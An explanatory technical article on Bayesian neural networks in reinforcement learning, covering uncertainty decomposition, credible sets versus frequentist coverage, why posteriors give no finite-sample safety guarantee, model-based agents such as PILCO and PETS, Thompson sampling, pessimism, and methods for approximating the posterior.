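# Bayesian neural networks as uncertainty estimators in reinforcement learning, and why they carry no finite-sample safety guarantee

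## What is a Bayesian neural network, and what would a finite-sample safety guarantee be?

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, whereas an ordinary network has a single value for each weight. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. The agent has to act while it still has little data, and the spread among the predictions of different plausible networks gives a measure of how limited the data are. Researchers use that spread to direct exploration and to keep agents out of situations their data do not cover. Whether it can also certify that an agent will stay within a limit on harm depends on the difference between a probability given the data already collected and a probability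 over the data that might have been collected.

### Reinforcement learning with a cost budget

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto describes an agent and an environment that interact over discrete time steps. At each step the agent observes a state s, such as the position and speed of a small car, and picks an action a. The environment then produces a new state and a numerical reward. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent learns by adjusting the policy to increase the return, the sum of future rewards. Most work discounts the return by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ between 0 and 1. The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy.

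The usual mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a discount factor and transition probabilities. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

Nothing in this model limits harm unless the designer writes harm into the reward. A constrained Markov decision process, which *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) defines compactly, adds a second signal, a cost c(s, a), and a threshold d. Write C(π) for the expected total cost of policy π in the real environment:

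C(π) = E[ c(s₀, a₀) + c(s₁, a₁) + c(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The agent must then maximise its expected return subject to C(π) ≤ d. Some versions discount the costs and others stop the sum at a fixed horizon. Cost has its own value function, the expected future cost from a given state. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) argue that keeping reward and cost separate prevents an agent from making up for harmful behaviour with a high reward.

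The budget limits only the expected cost. If d = 1, a policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode (one run from start to finish) meets the limit, and so does a policy that incurs no cost in 99 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the remaining one. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can also respect the budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter formulation, in which the total cost must stay under the threshold with probability 1. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, argue that this version needs a controller that tracks how close it is to a violation, because a fixed rule from states to actions is not enough.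 The theorem of Wendl and colleagues concerns the expected-cost version, so "safe" in it means that the average cost over the episodes a policy could produce stays within the budget.

### A distribution over weights

Suppose a network with weights w takes the car's position, speed and throttle setting as its input x and predicts the next position y. Ordinary training searches for one w that fits the data D. The Bayesian treatment starts with a prior p(w), which is a distribution over weights before any data arrive, and a likelihood p(D | w), which is the probability of the observed data if w were the right weights. Chang (2021), in *Bayesian Neural Networks*, gives the standard choices as a Gaussian prior with mean zero and the same variance for every weight, and an output equal to the network's prediction plus random noise. Chang also acknowledges that weights have no intuitive interpretation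 and that the Gaussian is popular because it is mathematically convenient. A prior chosen for convenience still shapes every uncertainty estimate computed from it.

Bayes' rule combines the two ingredients into the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) p(w) / p(D), where p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

Weights that made the observed data likely gain probability and the others lose it. A prediction then averages over all the networks that remain plausible, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

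p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Nobody can compute p(D) exactly for a network of any useful size, so practitioners approximate the posterior and average the predictions of a modest number of networks drawn from that approximation.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace Bayesian neural networks to MacKay and Neal. MacKay (1992), in *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks*, put error bars on a network's weights and outputs. Neal (1996), in *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, worked out what a prior over weights implies about the functions a network can represent. He also made the computation feasible with Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that draw samples from a distribution too complicated to write down in full.

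### Splitting the variance

A prediction can be uncertain because the environment is random (aleatoric uncertainty, which more data cannot remove) or because the data leave several networks in play (epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce). Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separate the two with the law of total variance. At a given input, let m(w) be the mean that the network with weights w predicts, and v(w) the variance of the noise it predicts around that mean. Then

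Var(y) = Var[ m(w) ] + E[ v(w) ]

where the variance and the expectation on the right run over the posterior. The proof takes two lines. For fixed w, the expected value of y² is v(w) + m(w)², so over the whole posterior it is E[v(w)] + E[m(w)²]. Subtracting the squared mean of y, which is E[m(w)]², leaves the formula. The first term on the right is the epistemic part and the second the aleatoric part.

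Take five posterior draws that predict the car's next position as 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.4 and 0.6 metres, each with a noise variance of 0.04. Their mean is 1.0. The squared deviations are 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.16 and 0.16, which average to 0.068. That is the epistemic variance. The aleatoric variance is 0.04 and the total is 0.108, or a standard deviation of about 0.33 metres. So more than three fifths of the predictive variance comes from disagreement among the draws, and on this model's account further data could remove it. (Five draws are few. Dividing the sum of squares by four, the usual correction for a small sample, would raise the epistemic part to 0.085.)

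Depeweg and colleagues used small problems to show why it is useful to separate epistemic uncertainty from noise. In one, they drew 750 points from a noisy curve, with many points at the centre and edges and few in between, and varied the amount of noise along the curve. Epistemic uncertainty, measured there by entropy rather than variance, rose where data were scarce. Total uncertainty did not identify those regions because noise dominated it. A second problem, closer to reinforcement learning, used 7,500 random transitions from a simulated system that returns the agent to the start when it crosses one boundary. Epistemic uncertainty peaked near that boundary, even though data were thinnest in another corner, because the dynamics near the boundary are harder to learn and need more data.

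Later work interprets the split more cautiously. Gillis and Trappenberg call it a modelling convention, because the same variability can fall in either part depending on the model class and on which features the network receives. For example, if wheel slip depends on tyre temperature and no sensor records the temperature, the variation in slip looks like noise. With a temperature sensor, the network could learn the relationship. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) studies models that imitate deterministic engineering simulations. The same input always gives the same output, so there is no physical randomness, and the nonzero "noise" variance that the models fit measures what they fail to reproduce.

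Bickford Smith and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) that the popular formulas only estimate how much uncertainty infinite data would remove, and that with finite data the estimate can be far off. They add that a model's predictive distribution reflects its assumptions and is not generally guaranteed to match reality. In the car example, the 0.068 measures how far the five draws lie from one another, not how far any of them lies from the truth. If all five rest on the same mistaken assumption about the road surface, the car may end up at 2.0 metres, three standard deviations from the mean.

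### Credible sets and coverage

A credible set contains a stated share of the posterior's probability. Suppose the posterior for the car's mean displacement at full throttle is roughly Gaussian, with mean 1.0 and variance 0.068. The 95% credible interval then runs from about 0.49 to 1.51. Coverage is how often the procedure that produced this interval yields intervals containing the true value. To measure it, one would return the car to its starting conditions, collect a fresh dataset of the same size, build a new interval, and repeat this a thousand times. If 700 of those intervals contain the true displacement, coverage is 70%, even though each is a 95% credible interval.

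Write θ for the unknown quantity and S(D) for the set built from data D. The two statements look alike on paper:

| | Credible set | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | P( θ ∈ S(D), given D ) ≥ 0.95 | P( θ ∈ S(D) ) ≥ 0.95 for every possible true θ |
| Random | θ, under the posterior | D, and therefore S(D) |
| Fixed | D and S(D) | the true value of θ |

Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay Between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, give the same pair of conditions for predictions of a new observation. Their coverage condition must hold for every data distribution in a stated class, with the probability taken over both the sample and the new observation. The Bayesian condition holds for the observed dataset, under the model's own predictive distribution. Both probabilities are legitimate, and they agree in favourable cases. But a Bayesian can verify the first column of the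 table using the model alone, whereas the second column depends on how the real environment generates data.

### The guarantee at issue

An agent that learns online deploys a sequence of policies, π₁ in the first episode, π₂ in the second and so on, each chosen in the light of the data so far. A finite-sample safety guarantee is a bound of this form:

P[ C(πₙ) ≤ d for every episode n = 1, 2, …, N ] ≥ 1 − δ

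C is the true expected cost in the real environment, not the model's predicted cost. The probability is over the noise in the environment and the agent's random choices, with the environment itself held fixed. The bound must hold for every environment in the class specified in the theorem. The designer chooses the permitted failure probability δ in advance, and the guarantee applies at the number of observations the agent actually has, whether that is fifty or fifty thousand.

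Because the words "for every episode" are inside the probability, the guarantee covers all episodes jointly. If instead each policy separately met the budget with probability 0.99, and failures were independent, the chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%.

Wendl and colleagues prove a theorem of this form at level 1 − δ, and Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove one at level 1 − 2δ in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, each under explicit assumptions about the environment and the model. Both proofs require coverage, meaning that with high probability the model's error bands contain the true dynamics at every state and action, in every episode. Being a credible set does not guarantee this coverage, so a Bayesian neural network alone does not provide a safety certificate.

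Several weaker kinds of result can be mistaken for a finite-sample safety guarantee. Asymptotic results describe the limit of endless data. *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2026), on wind power forecasting, derives as a corollary that epistemic variance vanishes asymptotically, but this does not establish how large the error is after two hundred observations. Similarly, Vignola and colleagues remark that many algorithms for constrained problems ensure safety only at convergence and may break the constraint before then.

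Averages hide failures in a different way. One disastrous policy may barely change an average over episodes if many other policies are harmless. An agent can also have excellent average performance over environments, weighted by the prior, and still fail badly in the environment where it is deployed.

Regret bounds concern reward. Cumulative regret is the sum, over episodes, of the gap between the best safe policy's expected return and that of the policy the agent used. If a bound on this sum grows more slowly than the number of episodes, the average gap shrinks to zero. Early episodes can still be poor, which is acceptable for reward. A bound of this kind would be a poor fit for harm. If total cost overruns grew like the square root of the number of episodes, 10,000 episodes would allow 100 units of overrun, all of which could occur in the first week. *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement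 Learning* (2020) lists sub-linear regret and constraint satisfaction throughout learning as two goals, each needing its own proof.

A good test score shows how a method performed in the runs tested. In an experiment outside the scope of their theorem, Vignola and colleagues tried a neural-network version of their method on a remote-controlled race car and report that it stayed safe at all times over three random seeds. If the seeds are independent trials, a method that broke the safety limit in 63% of runs would still produce three safe runs about one time in twenty. More safe runs would be stronger evidence of a low failure rate, but only for the car, track and learning procedure tested.

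## How does a reinforcement learning agent use a posterior?

A reinforcement learning agent can keep a posterior over the values of its actions or over the environment's dynamics, which determine how a state and an action lead to the next state. The agent can use a sample from the posterior over dynamics as a simulator to test plans. A sample of action values predicts the return that follows each action, but not how that return comes about. Agents use both kinds of sample to explore, to avoid actions they have little data on, and to decide when to stop or hand over control.

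An ideal Bayesian agent would need no separate rules for these uses. It would treat its posterior as part of the state and plan for how each action might change the posterior. This formulation is called the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. Fellows, Hartikainen and Whiteson (2021), in *Bayesian Bellman Operators*, call the resulting policies the gold standard for balancing exploration against reward. They also note that planning this way requires high-dimensional integrals that make the problem intractable, so practical agents use simpler methods.

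### A posterior over dynamics

PILCO, an algorithm from 2011, learned control tasks from very few trials by modelling the dynamics with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that suits small datasets but becomes slow as data accumulate. Gal, McAllister and Rasmussen, in *Improving PILCO with Bayesian Neural Network Dynamics Models*, replaced the Gaussian process with an approximate Bayesian neural network. Their test task was a cart that must swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it, in trials of 2.5 seconds that yield 25 transitions each. The method, Deep PILCO, evaluates and improves a policy as follows:

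1. Sample a set of starting states, called particles, and draw one set of network weights from the posterior for each particle.
2. Move every particle forward one time step, using its own weights.
3. Compute the mean and standard deviation of the resulting states, and replace the particles with fresh samples from a Gaussian that has this mean and standard deviation.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to the end of the trial without changing the weights, and add up the average cost at each step.
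5. Adjust the policy to lower the predicted cost, run it on the real system, add the new data and refit the network.

Over four random runs, Deep PILCO matched PILCO's cost within 26 trials and settled at about 0.3, compared with 0.4 for PILCO. When Gal and colleagues switched off the weight uncertainty and used a single network, the dynamics model had not converged to anything sensible after 75 trials. They explain that a single model's errors compound over a rollout (a simulated run), yet its late predictions look as precise as its early ones, so the optimiser sacrifices achievable performance in the first few steps to improve later predictions that are effectively noise.

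Step 3, moment matching, helped the optimiser. Without it, the particles split into two groups, one where the pendulum swung clockwise and one where it swung anticlockwise, and the policy got stuck. But moment matching also breaks the link between a particle and its weights. Without resampling, a network that overestimates the cart's speed would move its particle too far at every step. After resampling, the particle may start the next step from a position unrelated to that network's errors, so errors that should accumulate in one direction partly cancel.

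In *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) let the particles run without moment matching. Their algorithm, PETS, uses an ensemble of five networks. Each network is trained on its own random resample of the data and predicts a mean and a variance for the next state. To evaluate a sequence of actions, the algorithm places 20 particles at the current state, assigns a network to each, and moves the particles by sampling from the predicted distributions. The sequence's score is its total reward averaged over the particles. A search procedure generates new sequences near the ones that scored well. The agent then executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the new state, and plans again.

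A particle can either switch to a random network at every step or keep the same one for the whole rollout. Chua and colleagues point out that keeping one network matches the true dynamics, which do not change from step to step. It also lets them split the variance of a predicted trajectory into epistemic and aleatoric parts, as Depeweg and colleagues did for a single prediction. In their experiments, how particles were moved made only a minor difference to performance, and the choice of model mattered more. Ensembles whose members predicted variances did best on three of four simulated tasks, and a single network without variances did worst. On one task, a simulated running cheetah, PETS needed about an eighth as many samples as Soft Actor-Critic, a leading method without a dynamics model.

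Learned dynamics models have since become much more powerful. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the Dreamer agents, which learn complex behaviour entirely inside a learned model, and MuZero, whose model predicts only the quantities needed for planning. *World Models* still lists compounding prediction errors among the persistent challenges.

PETS averages over the networks, so its ranking of plans doesn't reflect how much the networks disagree. Suppose a fast route has predicted returns of 10, 10, 10, 10 and −20 under five posterior draws, and a slow route has a return of 3 under all five. The averages are 4 and 3, so an agent that averages takes the fast route. An agent that ranks plans by their worst return takes the slow one. This second rule is cautious, but a hazard that appears in none of the five draws has no effect on its ranking.

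### A posterior over values

The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. A posterior over dynamics and rewards implies a posterior over Q. To sample from it, one repeatedly draws transition probabilities and mean rewards and computes the Q-values for each simulated environment. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (O'Donoghue, Osband and colleagues, 2017) defines its value posterior this way. This definition is coherent, but it requires the dynamics posterior first.

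Many agents learn a distribution over Q directly instead of modeling the environment. This avoids predicting high-dimensional next states and resembles ordinary regression. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple version, the ensemble-DQN agent. It stores recent transitions and trains several value networks separately on the same data, with random perturbations that keep the networks different. The spread of their outputs at a state and action is a proxy for epistemic uncertainty about Q.

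Bayesian regression requires labels, which here would be noisy measurements of Q(s, a). The agent could obtain one by following the policy to the end and adding up the rewards, but this is slow and has to start again whenever the policy changes. Most methods therefore construct a target from a single transition:

y = r + γ Q_w(s′, a′)

Here r is the observed reward, s′ the observed next state, a′ the action the policy takes there, and Q_w the network's current estimate. Computing the target from the network's own estimate is called bootstrapping (unrelated to the resampled datasets in PETS). If the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the network estimates 50 at the next state, the target is 46, of which 45 comes from the network's estimate. If the estimate were 60, the same transition would give a target of 55.

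A likelihood assumes that the data do not depend on the current estimate, but here the targets do. Suppose the agent has taken action a in state s a thousand times, always receiving a reward of 1 and moving to the same state s′, but has hardly explored beyond s′. If the estimated value of s′ is held at 50 and the discount factor is 0.9, the dataset contains a thousand copies of the target 1 + 0.9 × 50 = 46. A Bayesian regression with noise variance 1 would then report a standard deviation of about 0.03 for Q(s, a). If the standard deviation of the value at s′ is really 20, the standard deviation of Q(s, a) should be 0.9 × 20 = 18.

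In *Bayesian Learning for the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, Ho, Singh and Guo (2026) list further faults in the usual construction, which treats each round of value learning as a regression with Gaussian noise. The frozen estimate inside the target is random because it comes from the previous round, but the posterior does not account for this randomness. When the target uses the best next action, it is also a nonlinear function of the reward and next state, so its noise is not Gaussian. They call the result an "uninterpretable posterior".

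Fellows and colleagues ask what such a regression does infer. The Bellman operator B takes any value function and returns the expected reward plus the discounted value one step later:

B[Q](s, a) = E[ r + γ Q(s′, a′) ]

For a fixed Q_w, the target y is a noisy observation of B[Q_w](s, a), because its average over possible next states equals that quantity. So the regression yields a posterior over Bellman operators. In the example with a thousand visits, the narrow distribution around 46 correctly describes the result of applying the operator once to the current estimate, but it is wrong as a description of the value.

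To get back to values, Fellows and colleagues average over the posterior, which gives what they call the Bayesian Bellman operator, and then search for weights w at which Q_w equals the operator's output. The dataset and the posterior both depend on w, and the gradient has to account for this. Methods that leave it out do not minimise any objective and may not converge. The main theorem shows that, as the number of observations goes to infinity, the posterior concentrates on the true operator, or on the closest one the model can represent. It gives no error bound for a finite number of observations.

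Ho and colleagues correct the likelihood instead. For a candidate Q, the Bellman equation implies that the mean reward must equal Q(s, a) minus the expected value of the best action at the next state. The observed reward can therefore serve as the data, and both terms in the subtraction use the same candidate Q rather than a frozen estimate. The agent has to know or approximate the expectation over next states, and their analysis covers finite sets of states and actions. Sampling is also hard when rewards are noiseless, because every newly visited state and action adds an exact equation, and the posterior lies on a thin surface. Loosening the equations makes sampling easier, but the loosened posterior can put substantial probability on policies that never reach the goal, even though the exact posterior rules them out.

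### How uncertainty adds up over time

In the example with a thousand visits, all the uncertainty about s came from s′. O'Donoghue and colleagues carry uncertainty backwards with a recursion of the same form as the Bellman equation. Let u(s) be the variance assigned to the value of s under a fixed policy, and ν(s) the local uncertainty, which comes from what the agent does not know about the reward and the next-state probabilities at s itself. The next state's value enters the return multiplied by γ, so its variance enters multiplied by γ²:

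u(s) = ν(s) + γ² E[ u(s′) ]

They prove an undiscounted version for episodes of fixed length, in which u is an upper bound on the posterior variance of Q. Mean rewards must lie in a known range, and the agent must not be able to return to a state within an episode. The local term is

ν = Var[ mean reward ] + Q_max² Σ Var[P(s′)] / E[P(s′)]

where P(s′) is the uncertain probability of moving to s′, the sum runs over next states, and Q_max is the largest value Q could take. Because of Q_max, the second part treats every error in a transition probability as though it could affect the largest possible return.

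The recursion adds variances, whereas many older exploration methods add standard deviations. O'Donoghue and colleagues compare the two on a choice between a single uncertain reward and a chain of H smaller ones with the same total variance. After n tries of each, the two options are equally uncertain. Adding standard deviations makes the chain's uncertainty look √H times larger, so an agent that favours uncertain options keeps returning to the chain. In their simulation, H was 10 and the chain was the worse option. The agent that added variances found the better action much sooner.

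Adding variances is correct because the errors in that chain are independent. Take a process that continues forever, with ν = 1 at every step and γ = 0.9. If the errors are independent, u = 1 + 0.81u, so u = 1/0.19 = 5.26 and the standard deviation is 2.29. Now suppose that every step has the same error e, also with variance 1. The error in the value is e(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10e, with a standard deviation of 10. Intermediate cases follow from the usual formula for the variance of a sum:

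| Correlation between the errors at any two steps | Variance of the value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.26 | 2.29 |
| 0.1 | 14.7 | 3.84 |
| 0.5 | 52.6 | 7.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 10 |

The local uncertainty is the same in every row, so independence is a substantive assumption about the environment and the model. Here it reduces the variance by a factor of up to 19. Even with a correlation of 0.1, the variance is nearly three times what the recursion gives. If the errors are fully correlated and Gaussian, the interval that the agent labels 95% (the mean ± 4.5) holds only about 35% of the posterior probability. The gap is wider for agents that plan further ahead. With γ = 0.99, the standard deviation is 7.1 under independence and 100 under full correlation.

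A neural network's errors are likely to be correlated across steps because the same weights produce every prediction. If the network has the wrong value for a road's friction, the error affects its predictions along the whole road. The condition that no state recurs does not remove the problem. O'Donoghue and colleagues note that this condition can always be met by giving each state a separate copy for every time step, but a car that passes the same bend twice meets the same friction both times, and a calculation that treats the two copies as independent ignores this. Gal and colleagues make a similar criticism of the original PILCO, which ignored the correlation of model errors over time and so underestimated uncertainty about later states.

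### Exploring with one draw at a time

Thompson sampling, which Thompson proposed in 1933, uses a posterior to guide exploration. The agent draws one hypothesis from the posterior, takes the actions that would be optimal if it were true, updates the posterior on the outcome and draws again. In a Markov decision process, the hypothesis is a model of the whole environment or a whole Q-function, and the method is called posterior sampling for reinforcement learning. Ho and colleagues explain that drawing a Q-function and taking its best action in every state amounts to choosing each policy with the posterior probability that it is optimal. The agent therefore tries promising but uncertain policies and stops trying them as the data rule them out.

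The agent must keep each draw from the posterior long enough to carry out the plan that is best under it. Suppose that a corridor takes ten steps to walk, and the posterior gives an even chance that there is a treasure at the far end. Each step carries a small penalty, the agent learns nothing until it reaches the end, and turning back ends the episode. An agent that draws once per episode walks the whole corridor half the time. An agent that draws afresh at every step has to draw "treasure" ten times in a row, which happens in one episode out of 1,024. The second agent will usually need hundreds of episodes to find out what the first learns in two or three, even though both have the same posterior. The ensemble-DQN agent that Lu and colleagues describe therefore picks one network at random and follows it for a fixed number of steps before picking again.

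The exploration rule of O'Donoghue and colleagues, which they present as a heuristic, only partly follows this logic. It adds a random multiple of √u to each action's mean value. Since u includes uncertainty from later steps, the first step into the corridor is attractive. But their approximate posterior has no correlation between states, so the draw at the second step is independent of the draw at the first.

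Thompson sampling does not protect against harm, even when the posterior is exactly right. If the posterior assigns a 5% probability to the hypothesis that an icy shortcut is safe and fastest, the agent takes the shortcut in about one episode in twenty until it learns otherwise.

### Pessimism, and handing over control

An agent that learns from a fixed dataset tends to choose actions whose values it has overestimated. Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0 and the agent's estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.5, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will overestimate its value by about 1.5 on average. Overestimates are largest where the agent has little data. An agent that was still exploring would take the action, get a lower return than it estimated and revise its estimate,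 but an agent limited to a fixed dataset cannot.

Pessimism counters this by scoring each option at its mean minus k standard deviations. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (Filos, Vértes and colleagues, 2022) uses a single rule for both exploration and caution, the mean plus β times the standard deviation. A positive β makes the agent seek uncertainty, a negative β makes it avoid uncertainty, and zero makes it indifferent. For a cost, higher values are worse, so a pessimistic agent adds the k standard deviations instead of subtracting them. With a budget of 1, a policy whose predicted cost is 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.3 passes at k = 1, where it scores 0.9, and fails at k = 2, where it scores 1.2.

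The penalty is only as accurate as the standard deviation used to compute it. Suppose one plan has mean value 10 and the local uncertainties of the worked example, and a second has mean value 7 and standard deviation 0.5. At k = 1, the second plan scores 6.5. The first scores 7.7 if the agent treats errors as independent, and 0 if it treats them as fully correlated. The agent therefore chooses the first plan under independence and the second under full correlation, even though the posterior means and k are the same. Most implementations leave this assumption unstated.

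When uncertainty is high, an agent can also brake, switch to a simple backup controller or call a human operator instead of choosing as usual. It does this when the disagreement among posterior draws exceeds a threshold. In the earlier car example, the epistemic standard deviation was 0.26 metres, so a threshold of 0.2 metres would trigger this fallback.

An agent can use epistemic uncertainty alone to decide when to collect more data, but not to decide when to slow down or stop. On sheet ice, the draws may all predict that the car's position will be highly random, and the car should slow down even though there is little left to learn. The agent must also detect disagreement between draws early enough to act on it. If an operator needs three seconds to take over, the agent has to roll each draw forward at least three seconds and check for disagreement anywhere along the way. The backup must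 also be safe from every state in which the agent might call on it.

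## How is the posterior approximated, and what does it cost?

An agent that uses a posterior to explore, plan or brake needs samples from it. Researchers approximate these samples by running a Markov chain over the network's weights, by fitting a Gaussian, or by training several networks and treating each as a sample. The least demanding methods need little more computation than one ordinary network. They save computation by leaving out part of the posterior, and the omitted part may be the disagreement between networks that a cautious agent needs to detect.

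### Why exact inference is out of reach

Bayes' rule divides by p(D), an integral over every possible setting of the weights. Approximating this integral on a grid with ten values per weight would require 10¹⁰⁰ likelihood evaluations for a network of only 100 weights. Linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior avoids this because its integral has a closed form. A neural network's output is not linear in its weights, and its integral has no closed form.

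The posterior also has many peaks, or modes, separated by regions of low probability. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, call it complex and highly multimodal. Some modes are equivalent because swapping two hidden units together with their connections leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 50 units therefore has 50!, or about 3 × 10⁶⁴, equivalent arrangements. Other modes correspond to different functions that fit the data about equally well. These matter more for uncertainty because the functions can disagree where data are missing.

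Even for a single mode, a full Gaussian approximation is too large to store. Its covariance matrix has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries for n weights, so 10 million weights require about 5 × 10¹³ entries, or some 200 terabytes at four bytes each. The weights themselves take up 40 megabytes. Storing one variance per weight and no correlations adds only another 40 megabytes, which is why that shortcut is popular.

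### Sampling by a random walk

Markov chain Monte Carlo avoids p(D) by moving from one setting of the weights to another. Each move depends only on the ratio of their posterior probabilities, in which p(D) cancels. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the version that Neal applied to neural networks, treats the negative log posterior as a landscape:

U(w) = −log p(D | w) − log p(w)

To produce a draw, the algorithm:

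1. gives the current weights a random momentum;
2. simulates frictionless motion over the landscape for a set number of small steps, computing the gradient of U at each;
3. compares the total energy H (U plus kinetic energy) at the start and the end, and accepts the new weights with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)), otherwise keeping the old ones.

The third step corrects the simulation's errors, so the chain's long-run distribution is the exact posterior. But each gradient uses the entire dataset. With 50,000 examples and ordinary training batches of 128, one full gradient takes as much computation as about 390 training steps. A draw that needs 100 simulated steps therefore equals about 39,000 training steps, which may be enough to train a network from scratch. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) found that variational inference,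 described below, needed about a hundredth as many operations as collecting 50 draws after 100 warm-up iterations, and that the gap widened as networks grew.

A sampling chain that would eventually visit every mode may visit only one in the time available. Sommer and Rügamer advocate sampling but concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network with a realistic amount of computation. Gillis and Trappenberg use a full-data study from 2021, the most computationally intensive run to date, as a reference for judging methods that need less computation.

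Stochastic-gradient Langevin sampling replaces the full gradient with an estimate ĝ from a small batch, and adds noise:

w ← w + (ε/2) ĝ(w) + √ε ξ

Here ε is the step size and ξ is standard Gaussian noise. Each update takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step. The noise keeps the weights moving around the region instead of settling near a peak. The method omits the accept-or-reject test, so its errors go uncorrected. A gradient estimate with variance V adds ε²V/4 to the variance of each step, on top of the intended noise variance ε. This extra variance is negligible only when εV is far below 4, and a step size that small makes exploration slow.

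Sommer, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?*, measured this error on ten-dimensional distributions with known answers. On one of them, the Langevin sampler's normalised squared error was 0.033 when the gradient noise was equal in all directions and 0.33 when the noise varied from place to place. A different sampler with exact gradients reached 0.0001. Their method, which rescales each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its noise, had an error of 0.093 when the noise varied from place to place. Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), in *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*, control the error by sweeping forwards through the batches and then backwards. Their bound on the bias grows with the square of the step size and the square root of the number of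 weights. The sampler explores the neighbourhood of individual modes, so it can have a small bias there and still miss other modes.

Current practice is to train several networks and start a sampling chain from each. According to Sommer and Rügamer, sampling then takes about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods and software took 10 or 100 times as long. They collect results on image classifiers with 11 to 73 million weights and on one language model, Llama 3, in which the sampler covered 218 million of 8 billion weights. In the language model, sampling detected unfamiliar inputs better than ordinary training did, scoring 0.95 against 0.80 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), but its loss on English text was slightly worse, at 4.40 against 4.20. Advocates chose these examples, some from their own work, and none involves an agent whose data change as it learns.

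Much of the remaining computation and memory is needed at prediction time. Every draw is a complete network, so 1,000 draws of a network with 10 million weights fill 40 gigabytes, and averaging over them takes 1,000 forward passes (evaluations of the network on an input). Sommer and Rügamer estimate that predictions from modern samplers can require up to 1,000 times the computing resources of those from a plain network, even with the work spread over parallel processors. They want researchers to compress large sets of draws into small ones, which they regard as a central unsolved problem.

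### Fitting a Gaussian

Variational inference turns the search for the posterior into an optimisation. It chooses a simple family of distributions q and looks for the member closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version, every weight has its own Gaussian, independent of the rest. The objective to maximise is

L(q) = E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL(q ‖ p)

where KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ log q(w) − log p(w) ] measures how far q has moved from the prior. The first term favours weights that fit the data. This objective works because of an identity:

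log p(D) = L(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior)

The left-hand side does not depend on q, so raising L(q) brings q closer to the posterior by the same amount, without requiring p(D). During training, the algorithm samples each weight by multiplying its standard deviation by a sample from a standard Gaussian and adding its mean. It then computes the loss and adjusts both the mean and the standard deviation. Gillis and Trappenberg note that learning both doubles the number of learnable parameters.

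Assuming that the weights are independent can remove most of the uncertainty. Suppose the data determine the sum of two weights much more precisely than their difference, so that in the posterior each weight has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.99. The best mean-field Gaussian gives each weight a variance of 1 − 0.99², or about 0.02. The standard deviation of the difference is about 2 in the posterior but only 0.2 in the approximation, so a prediction that depends on the difference looks ten times as precise as it should.

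Variational methods from the early 2010s could not keep up with the growth of neural networks, as *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction* (2025) recounts. An optimiser from 2024 called IVON changed this. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (2025) explains that its updates are almost identical to those of Adam, a standard optimiser for deep learning, and *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) puts its computational cost level with Adam's. IVON keeps a running estimate h of how sharply the loss curves along each weight, and sets that weight's standard deviation to

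σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ))

where δ is a weight-decay setting and λ a scale factor. Weights along which the loss curves sharply vary little between draws.

Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026), in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning*, used IVON in reinforcement learning to train two language models of about 7 billion weights on mathematics problems, with a reward for correct answers. The best variant drew four sets of weights at each training step and used each set for four of the 16 attempts at a problem. Its average benchmark scores were 44.0 for one model and 46.9 for the other, compared with 43.0 and 45.4 for the same learning algorithm without weight noise, which used nearly the same amount of computation. Standard errors were between 0.3 and 0.5 points, so the gains are modest.

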